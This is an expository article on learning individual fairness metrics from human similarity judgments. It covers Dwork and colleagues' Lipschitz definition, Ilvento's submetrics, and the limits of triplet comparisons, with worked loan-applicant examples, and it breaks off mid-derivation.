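# Learning individual fairness metrics from human similarity judgments

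## Individual fairness and the similarity metric it needs

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical diagnosis. It requires that two people who are similar for the purposes of the decision receive similar treatment. Checking a system against this standard requires a number for how similar each pair of people is, which the standard does not supply. Researchers at first assumed these numbers were given. In a small body of work since about 2018, researchers have tried to obtain them by asking human judges who is similar to whom and computing a distance from the answers.

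*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced the standard. Later work usually dates the paper to 2012, when it appeared at a conference. Its motivating case was online advertising. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a tracking network used website visitors' browsing, location and shopping to sort them into 66 market segments, and that Capital One used the segments to choose which credit cards to show them. A company that never asks about race can still steer minority customers toward worse offers, because months of browsing and shopping data can indicate a person's race.

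### The definition

A classifier, in this setting, is a rule C that takes a person u and returns a probability for each possible decision. For a loan, C(u) might be a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. The classifier is individually fair if, for every two people u and v,

d(C(u), C(v)) ≤ D(u, v).

D(u, v) is the fairness metric, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different the two people are for this task. Two applicants might be close for a car loan and far apart for a nursing job. The small d is the treatment distance, which measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. This notation follows *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019); Dwork and colleagues used d for people and D for treatment.

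Probabilities let the bank treat two applicants slightly differently when they differ slightly. If the bank could only answer yes or no, the treatment distance between two applicants would be either 0 or 1, and any two whose fairness distance was below 1 would have to get the same answer.

A function is Lipschitz if it stretches no distance by more than a fixed factor, and the inequality above is a Lipschitz condition with a factor of 1. Recent papers often leave the factor open. For example, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) requires the treatment distance to be at most c times the distance between people, for some constant c. Setting c to 2 has the same effect as doubling every fairness distance, so choosing c is part of choosing the metric.

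Dwork and colleagues considered two treatment distances. The first is total variation, also known as statistical distance. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the possible outcomes a, it is

½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

with the sum running over all outcomes. When there are only two outcomes this is simply the gap between the two people's chances of approval.

### Three applicants

Suppose A, B and C apply for a loan. Their fairness distances are 0.10 between A and B, 0.30 between B and C, and 0.35 between A and C. A classifier gives them scores of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.40, which are their probabilities of approval.

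| Pair | Fairness distance | Score gap | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

All three constraints hold. If A's score rises to 0.74, the gap between A and C grows to 0.34, which is still allowed, but the gap between A and B grows to 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.10. B can then object that someone almost identical for the purposes of the loan has a chance of approval 12 percentage points higher. The bank can fix this by lowering A's score to 0.72 or raising B's to 0.64.

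Every pair needs checking. If A instead stays at 0.70 and C drops to 0.34, A and B are still within their limit, and so are B and C, which differ by 0.28 against a limit of 0.30. But A and C differ by 0.36, which is more than their limit allows.

The condition does not determine who should score higher. Replacing each score with one minus itself gives A 0.30, B 0.38 and C 0.60, and leaves every gap the same. Dwork and colleagues left this open intentionally. One advertiser may want customers with good credit while another has a product for people with poor credit, and a single metric of creditworthiness can constrain both.

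Their second treatment distance, the relative ℓ∞ metric, compares probabilities by their ratio rather than by their difference, as total variation does. It divides the larger probability by the smaller for each outcome, then takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Between A and B the ratio is 0.70/0.62, about 1.13, for approval and 0.38/0.30, about 1.27, for refusal, so the distance is about 0.24. On this measure the original scores would violate the limit of 0.10. The two measures have different scales, so a similarity metric built for one will not suit the other. Total variation never exceeds 1, so its similarity metric has to place very dissimilar people at a distance close to 1. The relative metric has no upper bound, which is why Dwork and colleagues thought it might be the better choice. They took the idea from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for people whose records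 are in a database, and showed that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition.

### Metrics and pseudometrics

In mathematics, a metric is a rule for distance that meets three conditions. First, the distance between two things is zero if they are the same and positive if they are different. Second, the distance is the same in both directions. Third, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The three applicants satisfy this last condition, called the triangle inequality, because 0.35 is less than 0.10 + 0.30.

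Unlike a metric, a pseudometric allows two different things to be at distance zero. A fairness distance has to allow this because two applicants with different names and addresses may be exactly alike as borrowers, and individual fairness then requires their scores to be equal. Papers use "metric" for both, but for a fairness distance the looser sense is nearly always the right one.

Dwork and colleagues pointed out that the definition requires even less, only a symmetric, non-negative function that is zero between a person and themselves. The function need not satisfy the triangle inequality, but breaking the inequality gains little. If somebody set the distance between A and C at 0.50, the other two constraints would still keep the scores of A and C within 0.40 of each other. The inequality matters more for learning, because it lets a few measured distances limit the unmeasured ones.

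### Fair classification with a known metric

Individual fairness is easy to achieve on its own. A bank that approves every applicant with probability one half satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any metric. But the decision-maker, whom Dwork and colleagues call the vendor, also has its own goals. They represent these with a loss function, L(u, a), which gives the vendor's loss when person u receives outcome a. The task is then to choose outcome probabilities for each person that minimize the average expected loss while satisfying the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people.

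This is a linear program, meaning the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, and standard methods solve it efficiently. With two outcomes, there is one unknown per person, the score p, and each pair contributes one constraint, |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v), which is equivalent to two linear inequalities. The relative measure also gives linear constraints, since for each outcome u's probability may be at most e^D(u, v) times v's, and vice versa.

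With only three applicants, the program can be solved by hand. Suppose the bank wants to approve A and B and refuse C, and loses 1 for each wrong outcome. Its expected loss is then (1 − p(A)) + (1 − p(B)) + p(C). Without the fairness constraints, it would set p(A) and p(B) to 1 and p(C) to 0, and lose nothing. Under the constraints, the gap between p(B) and p(C) cannot exceed 0.30. The last two terms of the loss add up to 1 minus that gap, so the bank must lose at least 0.70. It can reach this minimum by approving A and B for certain and C with probability 0.70. C gets this chance, even though the bank wants to refuse C, because the metric treats C as not very different from B.

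The bank must satisfy the constraint, however large the loss. Dwork and colleagues did not want to rely on trusting the vendor, so they proposed that a separate party, which holds the data, should apply the rule. The vendor's preferences affect decisions only through the loss function.

The inputs take a lot of work to produce, because every pair of people needs a distance. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three applicants need three distances and a thousand need 499,500. A judge who settled one pair a minute would take more than 8,000 hours. The solution also covers only the people on the list. Dwork and colleagues noted that a vendor with access to a sample must also extend the classifier to everyone else.

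### What equal group statistics leave out

The more familiar standards of algorithmic fairness compare groups. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) defines many of them. Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equalised odds requires equal rates across groups among people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

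Group fairness standards constrain averages, so they guarantee very little to any one person. As Ilvento put it, someone who fares badly under such a standard can be sure only that someone in another group also fared badly, or that someone in their own group fared well. Under the Lipschitz condition, B knows that A's chances are within 10 percentage points of B's own, and the same is true of every other applicant at that distance from B, regardless of group.

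Dwork and colleagues gave three cases in which statistical parity holds but the outcome is unfair. A vendor can deliberately pick unqualified members of a minority, let them fail, and use their record to justify later discrimination. It can also aim an advertisement at minority members who are likely to want a product and majority members who are very unlikely to, so that equal numbers see it but almost all the clicks come from the minority. In the third case, the unfairness arises without malice. If the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance, an employer who selects for economics will pick the wrong people from the first culture, even while hiring equal shares from both. A good metric prevents these outcomes because it places qualified members of the two groups close together, so they must receive similar treatment.

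Individual fairness does not ensure equal rates between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that, under total variation and with a true metric whose distances go no higher than 1, the largest possible difference between two groups' average chances equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make it coincide with the other. In one of their examples, scaled to a population of 100, a low-credit cluster contains 9 of the 10 minority members and 9 of the 90 majority members. If this cluster is at distance 1 from the high-credit cluster, a lender may reserve its good offer for the high-credit cluster without breaking any constraint, and then 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority receive it. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that a hostile vendor could go further and show the low-credit cluster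 an advertisement designed to drive people away, which would remove most of the minority while losing little other business. For such cases they worked out a variant that imposes statistical parity and relaxes the constraints between the groups. A more recent survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), also warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could make disparities between groups worse.

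How much protection anyone gets therefore depends on D. If a metric puts two equally reliable borrowers at distance 1 because they live in different neighbourhoods, a bank can refuse everyone in one neighbourhood and still pass the test.

### Where the metric should come from

Dwork and colleagues called the availability of the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, they wrote, the metric captures the truth about who is similar for the task. Where nobody has access to that truth, it should be the best approximation society can agree on. They wanted the metric to be public and open to discussion and revision. They expected that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that the vendor would not choose it.

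They also argued that metrics of a sort are already in use. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test results. A cardiology project called AALIM was using heart sounds, ultrasound videos and physicians' reports to find patients similar to a given one, so that a doctor could see what colleagues had concluded about those patients. It did not, however, provide a distance in the form the definition needs. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) also cites credit scores and insurance risk scores as metrics that arise naturally. But such scores rank people by expected repayment or claims, and a further argument is needed to show that people with equal scores are similar in the sense that fairness requires.

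Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could supply part of the metric, mainly for pairs within the same group. They expected to need human insight and knowledge of the field for pairs from different groups, which are the pairs that charges of discrimination usually concern. At the end of the paper they posed an open question. Suppose there is a right metric that nobody has written down, and a panel of experts who can state the distance between any two people. Since experts are expensive, how many questions must one ask them to compute a metric that is within a fixed factor of the right one for every pair?

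Individual fairness requires a similarity metric, and Ilvento wrote in 2019 that this need "has prevented its use in practice". *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) described the same bottleneck. Its example is a program that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that such programs underdiagnose patients from under-served groups. Raising the rate of diagnosis for a whole group would be poor medicine, since belonging to a group does not give a patient pneumonia. These patients need X-rays with similar signs of pneumonia to get similar readings.

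Data alone will not produce the similarity metric. Olson and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without further context. For example, two X-rays may be similar when diagnosing pneumonia but very different when diagnosing a broken rib. The pixels don't determine which comparison is relevant, so someone who knows the purpose of the decision has to specify it.

### The arbiter

Ilvento calls the person who makes these judgments the human fairness arbiter. The arbiter is fair-minded, free of explicit biases and arbitrary preferences, answers honestly, and knows enough about the task to judge who is similar to whom. The arbiter does not have to explain the judgments or write down a formula, because Ilvento treats fairness as something a person can identify without necessarily being able to describe it. The aim is a metric whose results fair-minded people would accept. In the loan example, an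 arbiter might look at three files and say that A is closer to B than to C, without being able to list the features behind that judgment.

In most of the theory, the arbiter's distances are the fairness metric D, and Ilvento's main results depend on three simplifying assumptions. First, there is one arbiter, or several who agree on everything. Second, the arbiter's opinion does not change during questioning. Third, the arbiter's answers are consistent, so an arbiter who calls A closer to B than to C also gives A and B the smaller distance when asked for numbers. Real judges will sometimes violate each of these assumptions. Ilvento left the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy. Some critics doubt that similarity is the right basis for fairness at all.

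When a human arbiter judges similarity in place of a formula, the problem changes from defining the metric to measuring it. The arbiter can look at only a few people at a time and will tire long before judging all 499,500 pairs in a group of 1,000. An algorithm has to estimate the remaining distances. Overestimating a distance is more harmful than underestimating it, because only an overestimate can break the fairness guarantee.

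### Learning from a sample

No arbiter has seen most of the people a classifier will score. The usual way to reason about such cases is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The 2025 survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* credits Valiant's paper with changing the course of several scientific disciplines.

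In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm sees random examples from a population and has to find a rule that works on new examples from the same population. The rule need only be approximately correct, meaning that it may be wrong on at most a share ε of new examples. The algorithm may fail to find such a rule with probability at most δ, for instance because its sample was unrepresentative. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, the algorithm must have at least a 99% chance of producing a rule that errs on no more than 5% of new examples. Smaller values require more examples, and an algorithm counts as efficient only if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

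Rothblum and Yona applied this idea to fairness. The linear program guarantees fair treatment for the people in the data set. They showed that a guarantee covering every pair does not generally extend from a sample to the population behind it, but one that tolerates a small share of unfairly treated pairs does. Similarly, an arbiter judges only some people, so the most one can hope to prove about a metric learned from those judgments is that its distances are probably about right for most pairs of people the arbiter never judged.

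## Why a learned distance may be too small but must not be too large

Ilvento (2020) built a method on the fact that only overestimates of distance threaten individual fairness. If a bank uses distances that are too small, it will treat people more alike than it has to, but it will never treat them more differently than the arbiter allows.

Suppose D′ is a learned distance with D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) for every pair, and a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition for D′. Then

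d(C(u), C(v)) ≤ D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v),

so the classifier also satisfies the condition for D. Ilvento calls such a D′ a submetric. The argument assumes nothing about where D′ came from or which features it uses.

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) apply the same implication differently. They start from a finished model and look for the smallest metric under which it is fair, reasoning that people may find it easier to judge a metric than to construct one. If any metric is allowed, the smallest is the model's own treatment distance, which explains nothing. Within a family of simpler metrics, the smallest can be more informative. For a linear regression, it is the sum of the differences between two people's features, each multiplied by the size of that feature's coefficient, so people can see how much each feature is allowed to matter.

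### What an overestimate permits

The three loan applicants had fairness distances of 0.10 between A and B, 0.30 between B and C, and 0.35 between A and C. Suppose an algorithm learns the last two correctly but learns 0.25 for A and B. A bank that relies on these distances could give A a 0.70 chance of a loan, B 0.45 and C 0.40. The gaps are 0.25 between A and B, 0.05 between B and C, and 0.30 between A and C, all within the learned limits. But B's chance is 25 percentage points lower than A's, although the two are nearly identical and the arbiter would allow a difference of only 10.

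An auditor who has only the learned distances will not find the error, even by checking the triangle inequality. The distances 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 satisfy it, and given the correct distances to C, it allows any distance between A and B from 0.05 to 0.65.

### Allowing a small error

Arbiters round their numbers and algorithms approximate them, so Ilvento also defines a looser version. A learned distance D′ is an α-submetric if, for every pair,

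D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) + α.

The printed definition has a strict inequality, but the proofs use the non-strict one given here. The strict version would rule out α = 0, since everyone is at distance zero from themselves.

A classifier that obeys an α-submetric exceeds the true limit for any pair by at most α. Rothblum and Yona allow a similar slack in the fairness condition itself. They count a pair as unfairly treated only if the treatment distance exceeds the fairness distance by more than a fixed amount γ.

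Subtraction removes the error. Replace D′(u, v) with

max{0, D′(u, v) − α}.

The new distance never overestimates the true one, because D′(u, v) − α and zero are both at most D(u, v), the first by the definition of an α-submetric. If α is 0.05 and the algorithm has learned 0.14 for A and B, the corrected distance is 0.09, below the true 0.10. However, every pair with a learned distance of α or less drops to zero, and the bank must then give those two people identical chances. Subtraction can also break the triangle inequality. For example, distances of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The guarantee still holds, because the Lipschitz condition does not need the triangle inequality.

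The size of the largest overestimate is a crude measure of the danger. Ilvento considers a vendor that wants to disadvantage one group. Many small overestimates would let it move the scores of all the group's members a little further from those of similar people outside the group. A few large overestimates, if they are not concentrated on the group, are harder to exploit, because the accurate distances around them still limit how much scores can differ. Suppose the learned distance between A and B were 1, the maximum, but a fourth applicant were at a correctly learned distance of 0.06 from each. The scores of A and B could still differ by no more than 0.12.

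Subtracting α requires a known bound on the overestimates, which many methods of learning a metric do not provide. Olson and colleagues, for instance, prove that their learned metric approaches the true one as the number of people grows, but the errors can go in either direction and the theorem does not specify its constants. In experiments with true metrics that they generated themselves, their measure of a classifier's fairness differed by less than 1% between the learned and true metrics. That is encouraging, but it is an average over people, so it does not guarantee fairness to a particular applicant in B's position.

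### The cost of underestimating

The simplest submetric puts everyone at distance zero. It never overestimates a distance and needs no arbiter, but it forces the bank to give all applicants the same chance of approval. A bank that wants to approve A and B and refuse C would then do best by approving all three, with an expected loss of 1. Under the true metric, it could reduce the loss to 0.70.

Ilvento therefore asks for a second property, which measures how much of the true distance survives. A submetric is (β, c)-nontrivial if, for two people u and v drawn at random,

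Pr[D′(u, v) / D(u, v) ≥ c] ≥ β.

If β is 0.9 and c is 0.5, at least 90% of pairs keep at least half of their true distance. The definition counts all pairs equally, even though some may matter more to the decision. Ilvento notes that a submetric is little help in choosing between qualified applicants if it preserves distances among unqualified applicants but not among qualified ones.

### Measuring from one person

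To get a submetric that is better than zero, one can choose a single reference person r, called a representative, and ask the arbiter how far everyone else is from r. The learned distance between two people is the difference between their distances from r:

D_r(u, v) = |D(r, u) − D(r, v)|.

The estimate D_r(u, v) = |D(r, u) − D(r, v)| never exceeds the true distance D(u, v). By the triangle inequality, D(r, u) ≤ D(r, v) + D(u, v), so D(r, u) − D(r, v) ≤ D(u, v). Swapping u and v gives D(r, v) − D(r, u) ≤ D(u, v). D_r(u, v) equals one of these two differences, so D_r(u, v) ≤ D(u, v).

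If C is the representative, A is at 0.35 and B at 0.30, so the learned distance between them is 0.05. The original scores of 0.70 for A and 0.62 for B were fair, but they differ by 0.08 and now break the limit. The bank has to bring them closer together, for instance by raising B's score to 0.65.

How much this raises a bank's minimum loss depends on which applicants it wants to approve. The bank that wants to approve both A and B can still reach its minimum loss of 0.70, because it doesn't need to treat them differently. A bank that wants to approve only A has an expected loss of (1 − p(A)) + p(B) + p(C), and the first two terms add up to 1 minus the gap between p(A) and p(B). When the limit on that gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05, this bank's minimum loss rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

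The proof depends on the triangle inequality, which the definition of individual fairness does not require. If the arbiter put A and C at 0.50 and kept the other two distances, the distance between A and B measured from C would be 0.20, twice the arbiter's 0.10. Distances that violate the inequality can therefore lead to an overestimate even if the arbiter reports them correctly.

### Combining several representatives

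Each choice of representative loses different information:

| Representative | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Largest of the three | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| True distance | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Taking the largest learned distance for each pair is safe. If every submetric gives a number no greater than D(u, v), the largest of those numbers is no greater either. The same holds for α-submetrics, because each one exceeds D(u, v) by at most α, and so the errors do not add up. Another representative can only bring the learned distances closer to the truth. (Taking the smallest is also safe, and Ilvento suggests it for arbiters who disagree slightly.)

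With three people, any two representatives recover every distance. In a group of 1,000, a single representative r determines only 999 of the 499,500 pairwise distances exactly, about 0.2%. Among the other pairs, two people equally far from r get a learned distance of zero, although their true distance may be anything from zero to twice their distance from r. Ilvento shows that the learned distance falls short of the true one by at most twice the distance from r to the nearer of the two people, so a representative who closely resembles one member of a pair preserves that pair's distance well. Learning the distances from r doesn't require a numerical judgment for every person, because comparisons can replace most of them.

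Kleinberg, Slivkins and Wexler (2004) had studied the same calculation in *Triangulation and Embedding using Small Sets of Beacons*, for delays between computers on the Internet, where there are also too many pairs to measure. They point out that the largest difference over all the reference points is the best lower bound obtainable from those measurements and the triangle inequality alone. This bound can still be useless, because if everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, it is zero for every pair that does not include a reference point.

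They also proved a more hopeful result for metrics of bounded doubling dimension. In such a metric, one can cover any ball (all the points within some distance of a centre) with a limited number of balls of half its radius. A fixed number of reference points can then bring the upper and lower bounds within a factor of 1 + δ of each other for all but a share ε of pairs, however large the group is. In Ilvento's terms, the merged submetric is (1 − ε, 1/(1 + δ))-nontrivial. Whether people's similarity for a loan or a job has this structure is an empirical question.

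### When the order of distances changes

A submetric can rank similarities differently from the arbiter. In the loan example, the arbiter considers C closer to B, at 0.30, than to A, at 0.35. With B as the only representative, the submetric distance from C is 0.30 to B but 0.20 to A, which reverses the order. No submetric distance is larger than the arbiter's, so every classifier that obeys these limits is still individually fair.

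The reversal happens because the learned distance between A and C is 0.15 too small, while the arbiter's two distances differ by only 0.05. If no learned distance is more than 0.05 too small, any two distances that differ by more than 0.05 in the arbiter's judgment stay in the right order. Keeping the errors that small may require more representatives and more of the arbiter's time.

Even a perfect metric would not guarantee that treatment follows the arbiter's comparisons, because the Lipschitz condition limits only how large the gap between two people's chances can be. Scores of 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.40 for C satisfy all three true limits, yet they put C's chances closer to A's than to B's.

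Ilvento gives taxation as a case where this matters. Most people would think it unfair to tax the richest and the poorest at the same rate and middle earners at a different one. Suppose middle earners are at distance 0.5 from both the richest and the poorest, who are at distance 1 from each other. If the treatment distance is the difference in tax rates, taxing middle earners at 40% and the other two groups at 20% easily satisfies the condition.

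Something close to this can happen in tax enforcement. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service might select people for audit. Vertical equity, a term from public finance, means giving different people appropriately different treatment. In random audits from 2010 to 2014, the share of taxpayers who had understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income. But a random forest, a flexible machine-learning model, trained to predict who had done so selected mostly lower-middle and middle earners and nobody from the top fifth. Its audits recovered about $3 billion a year, compared with $6 billion for a simpler model similar to those the agency had used.

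Black and colleagues formalised vertical equity as a rule that the chance of an audit must not fall as income rises. Imposing it on the random forest reduced revenue from $3.05 billion to $3.00 billion. The rule needs a ranking of people by income, which a distance does not provide. It also permits equal audit rates for everyone, so it prevents higher earners from being audited less often than lower earners without requiring that they be audited more often.

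A direct way to force a difference would be to require a minimum treatment distance between dissimilar people. But Ilvento points out that no binary classifier can preserve the relative distances among three people who are all equally far apart, because at least two of them must get the same answer. Using probabilities does not help. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is the sum of the other two gaps, so all three gaps can be equal only if they are zero.

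A weaker minimum is possible. If the three people are all 0.30 apart, scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 keep every gap to at least half that distance. But the largest minimum that the scores can meet shrinks as the group grows. The scores of eleven people who are all 0.30 apart must fit within a range of 0.30, so at least two scores will differ by 0.03 or less.

Requiring a minimum gap in treatment would make underestimates dangerous too. If the learned distance between two very different people were too small, the minimum gap computed from it would also be too small, and a bank could treat them almost alike while meeting every learned constraint. The algorithm would then have to limit both overestimates and underestimates.

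## What relative comparisons reveal and what they leave open

An algorithm can avoid overestimating distances only if it has some information about how large they are. The arbiter could supply this by assigning a numerical distance to every pair, but people seem to find it easier to say which of two people is more like a third. Such comparisons give the order of the distances but not their size.

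### Five kinds of question

In a real-valued query, the arbiter states the distance D(u, v) between two people, u and v. In a triplet query, the arbiter says whether a is closer to b or to c. Ilvento records the answer as 1 if D(a, b) < D(a, c) and as 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. In a quad query, the arbiter compares two pairs, (a, b) and (x, y), and the answer is 1 if D(a, b) > D(x, y) and 0 otherwise. An arbiter can also say whether two people should be treated alike, or whether a particular decision about them is unfair.

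The table applies these questions to the loan applicants, with E as a fourth.

| Question | What follows from the answer | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are A and B? | D(A, B) = 0.10 | Put a number on similarity, consistently across pairs |
| Is A closer to B or to C? | D(A, B) < D(A, C) | Compare two people with a third |
| Which pair is further apart, A and B or C and E? | The order of the two distances | Study four people |
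| Should A and B be treated alike? | If yes, D(A, B) is at or near zero; if no, it is larger | Decide whether any difference matters |
| A's chance is 0.70 and B's is 0.62. Is that unfair? | If yes, D(A, B) < 0.08; if no, D(A, B) ≥ 0.08 | Judge one decision |

Ilvento assumes that real-valued queries take a great deal of effort to answer, and that each one may be harder than the last because the arbiter has to keep all the numbers consistent. Quad queries take slightly more effort than triplet queries because the arbiter has one more file to read. Gillen and colleagues, whose work Ilvento cites, rely on a judge who recognises unfair decisions on sight.

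### Evidence that comparing is easier

The usual argument against numerical answers is that people calibrate them differently. If people rate the similarity of red and purple from 1 to 7, one person's 2 may be another's 4, as Ellenberg and Jain point out in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019). They also prefer triplets to quads, because it is easier to say whether red is more like purple or green than to say whether red and green are more alike than a cow and a fish.

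Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested pairwise comparisons against numerical scores in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid crowdsourcing site. In each experiment, some of the 100 participants gave a number for each item, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both.

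| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
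| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so "errors" in those tasks are disagreements between participants. A later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), has different error rates but reaches the same conclusion. The city task is the closest to learning a metric, because choosing the more distant of two pairs of cities is a quad query.

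However, a comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a number from 0 to 100 can provide more than six. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give better estimates only if their noise is low enough, and they recommend checking this first on a few questions with known answers. There are no known answers for how similar two loan applicants are, so a bank could check whether its judges are consistent but not whether they are right.

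Psychologists have long known that people are bad at placing things on an absolute scale. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which people hear tones that differ only in pitch and label each with its rank. Listeners can easily tell neighbouring tones apart, but their labels convey at most about 2.3 bits, enough to identify about five tones. Their answers are also biased toward the previous tone and away from earlier ones. If arbiters behave similarly, the number they give for A and B will depend on which pairs they saw before.

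This is indirect evidence about fairness judgments, since the tones varied in only one respect and nobody judged their similarity. The explanation is also disputed. Stewart and colleagues proposed that people judge each tone relative to the one before. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested whether people can make such judgments. Participants saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and did poorly at reporting the size of the jump from the previous line. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, defended the theory against other critics but conceded that the model underestimates how much accuracy improves after large jumps. Relative judgments are evidently not always easy, but a triplet query doesn't require people to remember an earlier item or put a number on a difference, as the line task did.

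People often disagree when they answer triplet queries about similarity. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu et al., 2011) used triplets to reduce fatigue and avoid reconciling different people's scales. Participants answered 50 in about two minutes. On random triplets, two participants agreed 58% of the time about letters of the alphabet, 65% about floor tiles and 68% about neckties. Guessing would give 50%. If every question divided people in the same proportion, 58% agreement would correspond to a 70–30 split and 68% to an 80–20 split. Some of the disagreement may come from near ties.

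The question itself may also affect people's answers. *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (2023) notes that triplets can be ambiguous when objects have several attributes. A may resemble B in income and C in repayment history, for example. *VICE* (2022), which models how people judge objects, speculates that when a question has a fixed reference item, people may pick the reference's most prominent feature and compare the candidates on that alone. Ilvento has a similar concern about anchoring when an arbiter compares many people with the same representative.

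Absolute judgments also have the practical advantage of already being available to organisations. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, accept that comparing is easier but derive their triplets from ratings of individual defendants. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that triplets derived this way will contain more errors than direct comparisons.

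### Why order does not fix scale

If an arbiter answered every possible triplet and quad query without error, the three sets of distances below would all produce the same answers.

| Pair | D | D/10 | Square root of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.59 |

The answer to a relative query depends only on which of two distances is larger, so it stays the same if every distance is divided by 10, replaced by its square root, or transformed by any other strictly increasing function. The distances in all three columns stay between 0 and 1 and satisfy the triangle inequality, so those requirements don't determine which column is right. But the largest allowed score gap between A and B is 0.10 with the original distances, 0.01 after dividing by 10, and about 0.32 after taking square roots.

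No algorithm can get around this. Suppose an algorithm uses all the answers to produce a learned distance D′ that must never exceed the arbiter's distance D. The answers would be the same if the arbiter's distances were D/10, D/1,000,000 or any smaller fraction of D, so D′ can't exceed any of these and must be zero. An algorithm that uses only relative answers can therefore guarantee only the trivial submetric, under which everyone gets the same chance. If the algorithm may overestimate by α, the same argument shows that no learned distance can be above α. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because arbiters with distances D and D/10 would give the same answer at every step.

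Learning one distance rules out D/10 but can leave the other distances largely undetermined. If the bank knows that A and C are 0.35 apart, the order of the three distances and the triangle inequality still allow the distance between A and B to be almost anything from 0 to 0.35.

### What geometry can recover

Comparisons reveal more under stronger assumptions. Ordinal embedding is the problem of placing items as points in a space so that the distances between them agree with a set of comparisons. Since the 1960s, researchers had conjectured that the order of all the distances nearly determines a large set of points in Euclidean space, up to a similarity transformation (any combination of shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniformly resizing the whole set). *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved the conjecture, and *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro,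 2015) extended the result to triplets.

Geometry can rule out the square root if the number of dimensions is known in advance. If three people are at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, their distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with square roots of about 0.71, 0.71 and 1. On a line, the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two, so the square roots do not fit. They do fit in a plane, as the sides of a right-angled triangle. Geometry cannot rule out dividing every distance by 10, because the results still fit on a line.

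Arias-Castro's theorem also requires the points to fill a connected region more and more densely as their number grows. Ellenberg and Jain give an example in which the points form separate clusters instead. In a version for loans, one group of applicants lies between 0 and 0.05 on a line and another between 0.30 and 0.35. Moving the second group to between 0.80 and 0.85 changes no triplet or quad answer, because every distance between the groups grows by 0.50 and was already larger than any distance within a group. An algorithm could get all the distances within groups right and still permit a score gap of 0.75 between people whom the arbiter puts at most 0.35 apart.

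We don't know whether applicants meet these conditions. Ilvento argues that an arbiter can't hold a whole college application in mind and probably compares applicants on a few qualities, such as talent and work ethic. If so, the number of dimensions would be small, but applicants could still form clusters.

With a finite number of people, the recovery is approximate. Ellenberg and Jain analyse a line of length 1 on which no point is further than α from some person. Triplets show which end of the line each person is nearer to, people near the middle then serve as new end points, and so on. Once the line has the right length and direction, the position of each person is correct to within

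2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2).

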